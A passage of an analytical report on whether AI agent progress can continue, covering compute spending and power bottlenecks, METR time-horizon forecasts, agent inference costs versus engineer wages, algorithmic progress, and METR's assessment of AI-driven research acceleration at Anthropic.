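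Speeding up the whole industry's compute growth to fourfold a year would be very expensive. Epoch AI starts from about $1 trillion of spending on AI chips and data centres in 2027. If chip performance per dollar keeps improving by 49% a year, fourfold growth requires 2.7 times as much spending each year. Spending would reach $2.7 trillion in 2028, $7.2 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030, when it would equal roughly a sixth of the world economy's current annual output. Investors may stop paying well before then, and no economy could sustain this growth in spending for long unless AI itself made the economy grow much faster.

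Epoch AI's two accounts differ somewhat in tone. The November data page says that current trends "appear set to continue through 2030", while the May article says developers could use up their headroom within a few years. It also argues against a sudden "wall", because if spending on chips stayed flat, the stock of chips would keep growing for years, each generation would be better than the last, and companies could still train new models with the compute they had.

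### Power, chips and construction time

Even a well-funded company cannot immediately get everything a data centre needs. In its November 2026 World Energy Outlook, the International Energy Agency (IEA) expects data centres to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). This would be about twice today's use, but only about 3% of the world's demand. The difficulty is delivering so much power to a few places. *Data centers and AI* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that in several major markets, the data centres already announced would draw more power than the whole local system does at its current peak.

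*AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports that the IEA counted 93 large "AI factories" with a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts, about as much as Great Britain uses at its peak. If OpenAI's capacity kept tripling every year from 1.9 gigawatts, OpenAI alone would pass 50 gigawatts at the end of 2028. A year later it would reach 154 gigawatts, more than the 120 gigawatts the IEA expects all data centre operators worldwide to add by the end of the decade.

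The waiting times help explain why the IEA does not expect more. O'Sullivan gives the figures for buildings and power lines, and the newsletter *The IEA Weighs in* gives the rest, from an earlier IEA report:

| What a data centre needs | How long it takes |
|---|---|
| The data centre itself | 2 to 3 years |
| A high-voltage line or new substation | About twice as long |
| Transformers | 2 to 3 years |
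| Gas turbines | 5 years |
| High-end memory | 1 to 2 years |

A company can avoid waiting for the grid by generating its own power, usually from gas. Orders for gas turbines to power data centres rose 70% in 2025, according to Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. But companies had proposed 70 gigawatts of such gas plants and were building only 5.6. With a five-year wait, a turbine ordered today will arrive in late 2031.

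Chip production also has bottlenecks. An AI processor spends much of its time waiting for data unless it has very fast memory beside it, so manufacturers stack memory chips and join them to the processor in a single package. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists both the memory and this advanced packaging among the things delaying data centres. Factories could make more of each, but a new factory could ruin its owner if it opens just as demand falls, and *The IEA Weighs in* notes that manufacturers of the scarce parts are wary of expanding much in the short term.

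Five technology companies now invest more than the whole world invests in producing oil and gas, and most of their investment goes into data centres. Even so, the IEA's central forecast for data centre electricity use in 2030 has stayed close to the one it made in 2025, because of these bottlenecks. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, they make very fast growth less likely in the next few years, but investment in removing them could allow faster growth after 2030. But electricity use is only a rough guide to compute, since many data centres do other work and new AI chips use less power per calculation. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports a 17% rise in electricity use across all data centres, in a year when the world's AI compute tripled.

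Governments could slow the growth sooner. Local authorities can refuse permission for data centres, and candidates from both parties in the November 2026 US elections campaigned about utility bills blamed on data centres. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced AI development but has not become law.

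### A model of what a slowdown would do

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how slower growth in compute would affect METR's time horizons. It starts from the fact that the horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. In its model, developers use some compute to train models and some to run experiments, which lead to better training methods that make each unit of training compute more effective.

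Let *Y* be the time horizon, *C* the training compute and *A* the quality of the methods, so that *A* × *C* is the "effective" compute. The data fit a power law:

*Y* ∝ (*A* × *C*)^*γ*

Whitfill and colleagues estimate *γ* at about 0.454, so ten times as much effective compute multiplies the horizon by 2.8. For the methods, they borrow a standard equation from the economics of research, where *E* is the compute used for experiments:

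d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1 − *β*) × *E*^*λ*

The larger *λ* is, the more extra experiments help. The larger *β* is, the harder new ideas become to find as methods improve. If *E* grows steadily, the growth rate of *A* settles at *λ*/*β* times the growth rate of *E*. If training and experiments also keep their shares of total compute, the two equations combine into one:

growth of *Y* = *γ* × (1 + *λ*/*β*) × growth of compute

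Growth rates here are logarithmic, so quadrupling each year counts as growing twice as fast as doubling each year. The factors multiplying "growth of compute" are constant, so if compute grows half as fast, the horizon also grows half as fast.

This result assumes that progress in methods depends only on compute for experiments, and not on researchers, whether human or AI. Whitfill and colleagues call the assumption contestable, since it rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves AI faster and faster without more chips. When they add human researchers to the model and assume that staff keeps growing by 60% a year, halving the growth of compute slows the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Plentiful AI researchers could make a much bigger difference if ideas are scarcer than the chips to test them on.

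Whitfill and colleagues tested the power law by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members share the same training methods. A single value of *γ* fitted both families well over about four orders of magnitude of compute. The gains levelled off slightly for the largest models, and the researchers do not consider the test decisive.

They then applied the model to OpenAI's forecast of its compute spending, in which growth stays near its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. Agents would reach a one-month horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, they would reach it seven years later than if the trend continued. Longer horizons and higher success rates are delayed more because more of the doublings they need come after the slowdown begins. If the levelling off in the largest models is real, the delays grow, and a one-week horizon would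 arrive seven years late instead of two.

In this model, progress would continue even if compute were frozen. With *E* fixed and *β* equal to 1, for example, methods would improve by the same absolute amount each year. If they had been getting 3.5 times better a year before the freeze, the rate Whitfill and colleagues estimate, they would get 2.3 times better in the first year of the freeze, 1.6 times in the second and 1.4 times in the third.

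### From a work-week to a work-year with slower compute

If compute growth suddenly fell from fourfold to twofold a year, compute would double once a year instead of twice. If all progress comes from compute growth, agents' time horizon would then double every 7.2 months instead of every 3.6. If only half of progress comes from compute growth, that half would slow to half speed and the rest would continue as before. Overall progress would then run at three quarters of its earlier pace, and the time horizon would double every 4.8 months (3.6/0.75).

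| | Doubling time | From 40 hours to 2,000 hours | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 3.6 months | 20 months | Summer 2028 |
| Half of progress follows compute | 4.8 months | 27 months | Early 2029 |
| All progress follows compute | 7.2 months | 41 months | Spring 2030 |

A later slowdown would matter less for this milestone. If compute growth halved at the start of 2028 and all progress slowed with it, agents would reach a 2,000-hour horizon about six months late. They would be able to handle projects of 100 person-years, the size Newman thinks full automation requires, two and a half years late, in early 2033 instead of summer 2030.

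The time horizon's recent growth suggests the middle row is closer to the truth than the bottom one. The horizon now doubles about twice as often as it did from 2019 to early 2025, but compute has not been growing twice as fast. OpenAI's compute rose about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025. If the same growth in compute still produces as much progress as it used to, it accounts for about half of the current pace.

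Whitfill and colleagues' equations lead to the same puzzle. With *γ* at 0.454, a doubling time of 3.6 months would require effective compute to grow about 160-fold a year. Training compute supplies a factor of five, so methods would have to get about 32 times better every year, rather than 3.5 times. The forecast has already proved too slow for this reason. A trend that reaches a one-month horizon in 2029 reaches one week in 2027 or 2028, and the predicted slowdown would have added two years. Agents reached the one-week horizon in late 2026. This shows that the model leaves out something that has lately been important, but it does not refute the claim that slower compute growth would slow progress, because that slowdown has yet to happen.

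### Was the recent pace a one-off?

*METR Time Horizons*, the early 2026 post that expected the fast pace to ease, proposes that the missing factor is the growth of reinforcement learning from a very small share of training compute. Suppose a developer raises reinforcement learning from 1% to 50% of its training compute over two years, while its total training compute grows fivefold a year. Compute for reinforcement learning then grows 1,250-fold. If the total keeps growing at the same rate, compute for reinforcement learning can grow at most 50-fold over the next two years, even if the developer stops every other kind of training.

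The best score on Epoch AI's general index of model ability has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. Models without reasoning training had improved by six points a year. The faster rise shows that the new method helped a great deal, but we can't tell from it whether the effect is temporary or lasting.

The post's best guess was that progress would start to slow in 2026 and return in 2027 to the old trend, with agents' horizon doubling every seven months. Agents would keep their earlier gains, so their horizon would stay about ten times as long as the old trend would have given them. The author also thought progress might speed up instead, if AI made research at the AI companies more productive.

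METR's results from November 2026 allow an early check on whether progress is slowing. Claude Opus 4.5, released a year earlier, had a time horizon of about five hours. If horizons had doubled every seven months since then, the best would now be about 16 hours. This fits Cotra's calculation that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. If horizons had kept doubling every 3.5 months, the best would be 54 hours. If the pace had slowed steadily from the faster rate to the slower one over the year, it would be about 30 hours.

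The actual figure is about 40 hours. An immediate return to the old trend therefore looks unlikely, but 40 lies between the predictions for a gradual slowdown (30 hours) and no slowdown (54 hours), and METR's measurements are too imprecise to distinguish the two. METR's fitted doubling time of 3.6 months favours no slowdown, though a line fitted to several years of models would be slow to show a recent change. Measurements from 2027 will be a better test, because the old pace returns in full that year in the post's forecast.

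A slowdown in compute would matter more if the post is right that the boost from reinforcement learning is over, because most further progress would then depend on compute. Halving the growth of compute would lengthen the doubling time for agents' time horizons from seven months to 14, and agents that can now do a week's work would not manage a year's until mid-2033. That would be slow enough to count as a capability plateau if job-level parity requires horizons of a year or more. Such a plateau would require both slowdowns, and neither is clear in the data so far.

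## Do agents cost less to run than engineers cost to employ?

A developer can spread the cost of training a model over all its users, but inference compute costs money every time an agent attempts a task. If time horizons grew mainly because developers spent more on each attempt, an agent able to do a month's work might cost as much as the person it replaced. Few companies would then use the best models, and deployment would plateau. So far, successful attempts have been very cheap compared with wages, but failed attempts and human checking cost much more.

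### What an hour of an agent's work costs

METR lets agents keep working until more spending stops helping, so its time horizons measure what a model can do at almost any price. *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (Ord, December 2025) estimates that price as an hourly rate, dividing the cost of a task at an agent's 50% horizon by the length of the horizon. By this measure, an agent that spends $60 on a task that takes a person two hours costs $30 an hour, however fast the agent works.

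Ord read the costs off a METR chart of time horizons against spending. Human engineers cost about $120 an hour. At their most economical, agents cost between 40 cents and $40 an hour, but they quickly became more expensive on longer tasks. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. The total was roughly $10 for the shorter task and $240 for the longer one, which cost about 25 times as much even though it was less than three times as long. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half.

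Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord concluded that unsustainable spending had driven part of METR's trend, and that practical use would fall further and further behind it. He considered the evidence moderate because the chart covered few models and METR had estimated OpenAI's costs from the prices of the older o1.

Ord's method also probably overstates the costs. The spending on METR's chart is the limit for each task, and most tasks use much less. Raising the limit lengthens the horizon partly because the agent can then finish a few very long tasks, and Ord's calculation divides the budget for those tasks by a much shorter horizon. METR's records of individual runs avoid this problem. At public token prices, GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours cost a median of $1.29, about 1% of an engineer's wages or less. Across leading models, successful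 runs near the time horizon have cost roughly 3% of wages, and that share has not risen as horizons have grown. Epoch AI's reconstruction of gotree cost $251, also a small fraction of the $9,600 to $81,600 an engineer would earn for the 2 to 17 weeks of work at $120 an hour.

These are the costs of successes only, and a company also pays for failures. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a test of long jobs on a computer's command line, reports that GPT-6 Astra spent an average of $101 on each task it solved and $664 on each it did not. The roughly 77 tasks cost $30,581 in total, which implies that it solved a little under half of them and that each solved task cost about $840 once failures are included. An engineer at $120 an hour costs that much for seven hours' work, so the agent would be cheaper only on tasks that take a person longer than that. Stopping agents earlier would save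 much of the money but lose the successes that come late.

In July, METR (2026) proposed the *expenditure horizon*, a measure that counts all these costs. It is the budget above which people achieve more per dollar than agents do. METR tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had needed very roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain in speed, including time spent on failed ideas. According to The Decoder, METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve a version that people had already heavily optimised, and the models made only small contributions. For this kind of work, an agent can be poor value even if its tokens are cheap, because spending more brings so little improvement.

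### Falling prices and rising bills

All the models in Ord's analysis were among the best available when they came out, and an ability is usually most expensive when it is new. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do the same for 0.04 cents. Prices fell fastest just after a model first reached a score, at 75-fold a year, and two years later they were falling 4.7-fold a year.

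The five benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games, but not programming. On Aider Polyglot, a test of code editing, the cost of a given score has halved every one to two and a half months, depending on how the trend is fitted. At 13-fold a year, it would halve in a little over three months. The Aider record is short, however, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of the yearly fall in cost for AI in general ranging from about threefold to a thousandfold.

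Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, explains why prices fall. Developers train small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones, and newer models often need fewer steps to reach an answer. In April 2025, a model used about 43 million tokens to score 27% on the mathematics test FrontierMath. By December, another model needed only about 5 million, and the total cost fell to about a third even though each token cost more. Better chips also help. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the computing power of its AI chips grew 2.6-fold.

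Artificial Analysis has found similar falls in the average cost per task on its general index of model ability. In June, Claude Fable 5 had the top score, 60, at $3.25 per task (Artificial Analysis, 2026). About three weeks later, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59 at $1.04, as The Decoder reports. In November, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol matched the score of September's GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task.

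The newest abilities can still cost more than the previous ones did. OpenAI charged 2.5 times as much per token for GPT-6 Astra at release as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Users also give better agents bigger jobs. Suppose that last year the best agent could do a four-hour task for $40. This year the same task costs $3, but the best agent can now do a 40-hour task for $400. The price of the four-hour task has fallen about 13-fold, while the bill for the hardest task has risen tenfold. The best agent still costs $10 per hour of human work it replaces, so it is as competitive with engineers as it was before. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* makes the general point that rising bills threaten automation only if the compute for a task costs more relative to what a person would cost for the same task.

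Even when new abilities are too expensive at first, falling prices limit how long they stay that way. The price would have to fall by a factor of 2.9 to get from o3's $350 an hour to an engineer's $120. That takes about five months if prices fall 13-fold a year, or eight months if they fall fivefold, the low end of Epoch AI's earlier estimate. If the cost of the best agents relative to wages tripled every year, while the price of a given ability kept falling 13-fold a year, the wait for an affordable price would lengthen by about five months each year. The time horizon that companies could afford would then double every 5.1 months instead of every 3.6, which is slower but far from a plateau.

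Prices may not keep falling this fast for work in real codebases. Epoch AI warns that small models trained to imitate large ones do especially well on benchmarks but tend to be more brittle elsewhere. It also warns that models below some size may be unable to work as capable agents. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that part of the fall may come from AI companies selling at a loss.

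### Failed attempts and checking

Consider a task that takes an engineer eight hours and costs $800 in wages. An agent's attempt costs $40 and succeeds half the time, and somebody has to check each result. If the checker catches every failure and the agent tries again, the expected cost is

(attempt + checking) / chance of success

When checking costs $100, this comes to (40 + 100)/0.5, or $280, and the company saves almost two thirds of the wages. When checking costs $400, it comes to $880, and the company would do better to give the task to an engineer. Cheaper compute hardly changes this, but better reliability does:

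| | Checking costs $100 | Checking costs $400 |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | $280 | $880 |
| Each attempt costs 13 times less | $206 | $806 |
| The agent succeeds 80% of the time | $175 | $550 |

Checking can matter more than compute. If checking costs $400, even free compute would lower the agent's cost only to $800, the same as the engineer's. At the original price and success rate, the agent saves money as long as checking costs less than $360, or 3.6 hours of an engineer's time.

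How long it takes to check a change depends on the task. At the online shop, running the ticket's tests takes seconds, but an engineer could need half a day to make sure the change hasn't broken refunds, the second checkout or the nightly report.

The formula also assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, but agents tend to fail repeatedly on the same tasks. A company might therefore let the agent try once and give any failure to an engineer, at an expected cost of $540 with cheap checking or $840 with expensive checking. If the checker misses a fault in one accepted result in 20, and each fault costs $5,000 to fix, that adds $250 per task, about three times the $80 cost of two attempts.

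People also spend time helping agents before the work is ready to check. In September, OpenAI reported that over the previous six months people had stepped in at least once on more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. Another reader of Roodman and Bye's article expects the full price of finished work, including retries and human approval, to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year. That seems likely, because engineers' wages are not falling and companies can cut the cost of checking only by checking faster or less often.

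### What companies spent in 2026

By mid-August, OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at list prices, and the 90th percentile was above $7,000. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* describes a pace that no budget could sustain for long, although OpenAI's own costs may be below list prices.

Other companies spent less but still found the bills alarming. *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026) cites research by the finance company Ramp that found the heaviest users of AI were spending about $7,500 per employee a month. *从"Token竞赛"到"Token节流"* (Zhang), an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports that Uber had used up its AI coding budget for the year by April. Uber then limited each employee to $1,500 a month per tool. Some Microsoft engineers were spending $500 to $2,000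 a month on Anthropic's Claude Code alone. *AI Spending Cuts Hit Apple and Big Tech Engineers* (Blake, 2026) reports that in October Apple cut some engineers' daily allowance from $300 to $200.

For comparison, an engineer at Ord's $120 an hour costs $240,000 for a 2,000-hour year. The daily figures in this table assume 250 working days:

| | Reported figure | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI researcher at the 90th percentile | over $7,000 a day | over $1.75 million |
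| Median OpenAI researcher | over $600 a day | over $150,000 |
| Companies that use AI most, per employee | $7,500 a month | $90,000 |
| Apple's new limit for some engineers | $200 a day | $50,000 |
| Uber's limit, per tool | $1,500 a month | $18,000 |
| Some Microsoft engineers, Claude Code only | $500 to $2,000 a month | $6,000 to $24,000 |

Limits on employees' AI use became common during the year. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta and AT&T also set caps, and *'Tokenmaxxing is not what we are optimizing for'* (Moore, 2026) reports new limits at Microsoft in August. According to *AI is getting the travel-policy treatment* (Waterschoot, 2026), a leaked memo from the consulting firm Accenture described central funding of $29 per person a month for Claude, with anything above that charged to projects, but Accenture denied setting a firm limit. Databricks, a data software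 company, set no limit for its engineers. Companies also cut costs without reducing use, by sending only the hardest requests to the most expensive models, according to The Information's *Cognition’s Plan to Limit Tokenmaxxing to the Most Efficient Engineers*.

These limits are only weak evidence that agents cost more than engineers for the same work, because some of the spending was wasted. Amazon had ranked employees by how many tokens they used, and scrapped the ranking after it found that they were using tokens needlessly to climb it. The limits do suggest that companies doubted the value of more use. If another $18,000 of agent work reliably replaced even a tenth of an engineer, worth $24,000 a year, Uber would gain by raising its limit. Shortly before Uber set the limit, one of its senior executives said that the productivity gains were not clear enough to justify the cost.

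*'Token discipline will not emerge through developer choice alone'* (Hale, June 2026) reported a forecast that companies' spending on AI coding will overtake developers' salaries by 2028. That could happen even if agents were far cheaper than engineers on every task, because one engineer can run many agents. By mid-August, agents at OpenAI's research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day a person worked.

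## Can better algorithms, and AI that does AI research, sustain progress?

If chips, power or money slow the growth of compute, developers can look for methods that do more with the compute they have. Coding agents now help them find such methods, and better methods produce better agents. People who expect progress to continue argue that this loop can make up for slower growth in compute. The loop would help much less if new methods work well only on ever larger computers, or if AI research depends on experiments that extra researchers cannot replace.

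### Measuring algorithmic progress

To measure *algorithmic progress*, researchers choose a fixed result and track how much compute developers need to reach it. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, used the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition program, as that result. By 2019, developers needed 44 times less training compute to match it, a halving about every 15 months. For language models, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, cite an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given performance fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, it halves every nine months. Whitfill and colleagues used a faster rate of 3.5-fold a year in their forecast of time horizons.

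These figures are quite uncertain. Developers with better methods have also tended to use more compute, so it is hard to tell which helped. Gundlach and colleagues mention an argument that correcting for this would cut the 22,000 figure by a factor of about ten, leaving a twofold gain each year.

Most estimates are also indirect. As *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains, researchers usually assume that ability depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the methods, and credit the methods with any gains that compute does not explain. Economists estimate productivity the same way. For AI, this means assuming that a better method saves the same fraction of compute for a small model as for a large one.

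### Methods that pay off only at large scale

Gundlach and colleagues tested that assumption. They took small language models, removed one innovation at a time and measured how much more compute the models needed to reach the same accuracy. Most innovations saved less than half the compute. Combining them gave a 7.9-fold saving, less than the 21.7-fold saving predicted by multiplying the separate savings. Other innovations in the literature added less than another factor of ten, so the total at small scale came to under 100-fold, far short of 22,000-fold.

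Most of the missing gain came from methods whose advantage grows with compute. The most important was the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design, the LSTM, after 2017. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times less to reach a higher level. The researchers estimate that its advantage was about 77-fold with the compute developers had in 2017.

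Their full reconstruction accounts for a 3,360-fold gain by 2023. The Transformer contributed a factor of 352, and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training text contributed a factor of 3.7. Together, they make up 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

A method whose advantage grows with scale can look like steady progress even when nobody is inventing anything. If a method's advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, a developer whose compute grows fivefold a year would see efficiency rise 62% a year from that method alone. The gain would fall to 23% if compute only doubled each year, and to zero if compute stopped growing. A slowdown in chips would then slow algorithmic progress too.

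*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* applies this to AI that does research. In an extreme case, better methods improve a model only if the developer has enough compute to use them. Automated researchers might then find much better methods, but models would not improve much until the developer installed more chips.

The evidence for this is weaker for coding agents than for older language models. The largest model in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, tens of thousands of times fewer than GPT-4, so the figures for large models are extrapolations. The figures also stop in 2023 and cover only learning to predict text, whereas coding agents have since improved a great deal through reinforcement learning. Time horizons have recently doubled about twice as often as before, but compute has not grown twice as fast, so something other than scale has probably helped.

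### How the loop could work

Until recently, AI companies could increase research labour only by hiring. An AI system that does research adds labour that becomes more productive, and cheaper to run, as methods improve. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe the loop with an equation like the one in the time-horizon forecast:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^*φ* × *F*^*λ*

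*A* is the quality of the methods and *F* is research effort. The smaller *φ* is, the harder new ideas become to find as methods improve. *λ* is at most 1, and it falls as researchers duplicate more of one another's work.

Suppose an AI system can do everything a human researcher does. If methods become twice as efficient, the company can run twice as many copies on the same chips. If research effort also doubles, the growth rate of *A* changes by a factor of 2^(*φ* + *λ* − 1). With *φ* at 0.4 and *λ* at 0.8, growth becomes 15% faster after each doubling, so progress accelerates without new chips. With *φ* at 0 and the same *λ*, growth becomes 13% slower after each doubling. Whitfill and Wu cite earlier work that found acceleration possible, but the evidence was mixed.

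AI could keep improving at software engineering without runaway acceleration. If compute and methods contribute equally to progress, and the growth of compute halves, methods would have to improve 1.5 times as fast as before to keep the overall pace. That is much less demanding than runaway acceleration, although less compute would also mean fewer experiments.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

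The best evidence that the loop has begun comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives most of the assessment's details. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens.

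Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The published measurement behind this is AECI, Anthropic's version of the index in which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks:

| What METR estimated | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
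| AECI, other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times the old rate, making about two years' worth of progress in one. But the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the wider range comes from different assumptions about the relative difficulty of the benchmark tasks, and that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. At the bottom of the wider range, progress hardly accelerated.

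METR suggests two possible explanations for the 1.4 figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If Anthropic had an unusually slow period before late 2025, part of its later speed-up was catching up, which is weak evidence of how fast the best available agents will improve.

Scores for Anthropic's newer, unreleased models continued along the steeper trend line, which strengthens the case that the faster progress will last. Without those scores, as Mowshowitz points out, one could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the rate of progress had otherwise stayed the same. METR had the scores but did not test the unreleased models itself.

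### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration and that other factors were more important in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now try far more ideas with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no common view.

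The 80% is AI's share of the increase in speed. If Anthropic's progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI supplied 80% of the extra 0.9, progress without AI would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. AI therefore makes progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. If the true acceleration is 1.4, AI makes progress about 1.3 times as fast.

Another possible explanation is the arrival of reasoning models, which steepened the trend on Epoch AI's general index. But the first reasoning models appeared during METR's baseline period, so their arrival alone does not easily explain a second acceleration after October 2025.

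Anthropic redacted most of METR's key evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts. The company said the information could help other developers go faster. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. Bot Mutiny reports that METR disclosed a possible conflict of interest. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

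According to METR, AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". The Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) also reports METR's warning that the acceleration may apply only to work that a program or a language model can grade.

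### Anthropic's own estimate

Anthropic's published estimates have risen during the year but remain below METR's. In April it said AI's effect was well short of a sustained doubling of the company's overall pace. In August it reported a significant speed-up that had not yet reached a doubling. Anthropic was less definite in the private version of the August report. According to Brinsa, its central estimate there was just below a doubling, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be more than a doubling.

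METR calculated from data in the private report that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed its early-warning threshold. Chan and Huamani report that METR thought the public version understated the acceleration overall.

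In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at judging how much AI helps them.

The argument over 1.97 matters mainly because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress. In early November, the company told prospective investors that it might imminently meet that threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues from METR's report that it already has. The gap between 1.9 and 2 matters little for judging whether progress will continue, because it is small compared with the uncertainty in both figures. The comparison with an earlier forecast is more informative. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and even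 the 1.4 estimate is above that.

### Why AI-written code is weak evidence

Claude writes a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic adds to its production codebases, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). This share alone is weak evidence that development is faster. If an engineer spends as long checking Claude's code as writing it would have taken, Claude could write all the code without saving any time.

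The amount of code is slightly better evidence. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic itself says that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose conclusions some colleagues dispute, tried to work out what it implies for research. If coding took up half of a researcher's time before AI and the rest of the job has not become faster, his simplest model gives

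output = code^½ = 8^½ ≈ 2.8

The square root accounts for extra code becoming less useful when a researcher has no more time to choose experiments and interpret results. The answer stays between 2.75 and 2.91 over a wide range of assumptions about how well coding can replace the other work. Kwa's central estimate is lower, about 2.5, because AI may speed up unimportant code more than important code.

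Getting from a researcher's output to progress in AI takes two more steps. Kwa uses Greenblatt's suggestion that the speed of research rises with the 0.55 power of labour, because experiments also need compute. Faster improvement in methods then speeds up only the part of progress that comes from methods. The table assumes that this part is half. Its second column uses the central estimate from an early METR trial, in which developers wrote 1.83 times as much code when they could use AI:

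| Compared with the time before AI | If all the extra code is useful | If AI code is 1.83 times as long |
|---|---|---|
| Useful code per engineer | 8 times | 4.4 times |
| A researcher's output | 2.8 times | 2.1 times |
| Speed at which methods improve | 1.8 times | 1.5 times |
| Overall progress | 1.39 times | 1.25 times |

An eightfold rise in code might therefore mean only 25% to 39% faster progress. The figure could be lower if much of the new code would not have been worth writing by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include redoing all of a project's statistics for a single check and writing a program that draws the links between a project's tasks. METR (2026) surveyed AI users about speed and value separately because people may do more of whatever AI does quickly.

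Cotra does the calculation in reverse, starting from a doubling of overall progress. If methods supply half of progress, they would have to improve three times as fast. If labour and compute matter equally for research, researchers would have to work nine times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration comes from AI gives a range of roughly four to nine. Cotra raises this to about ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner and the later ones take more work.

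In informal emoji polls in October, Anthropic's staff gave a similar average estimate, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence. When staff reported a fourfold gain in the spring, Redwood Research, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, considered it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having every employee do everything four times faster.

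A tenfold gain would be hard to get from coding alone. By the method in the table, code per engineer would have to rise more than 50-fold before coding agents doubled overall progress. If METR's estimate is right, AI must be helping with much more than writing code, or other causes must matter more than METR thinks. METR's assessment covers October, while Kwa's figures cover only the second quarter, so AI may well be helping with more. But if essential tasks that AI cannot speed up used to take a tenth of a researcher's working time, AI could not make the researcher more than ten times faster, even if it made everything else instant.

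### Can researchers replace experiments?

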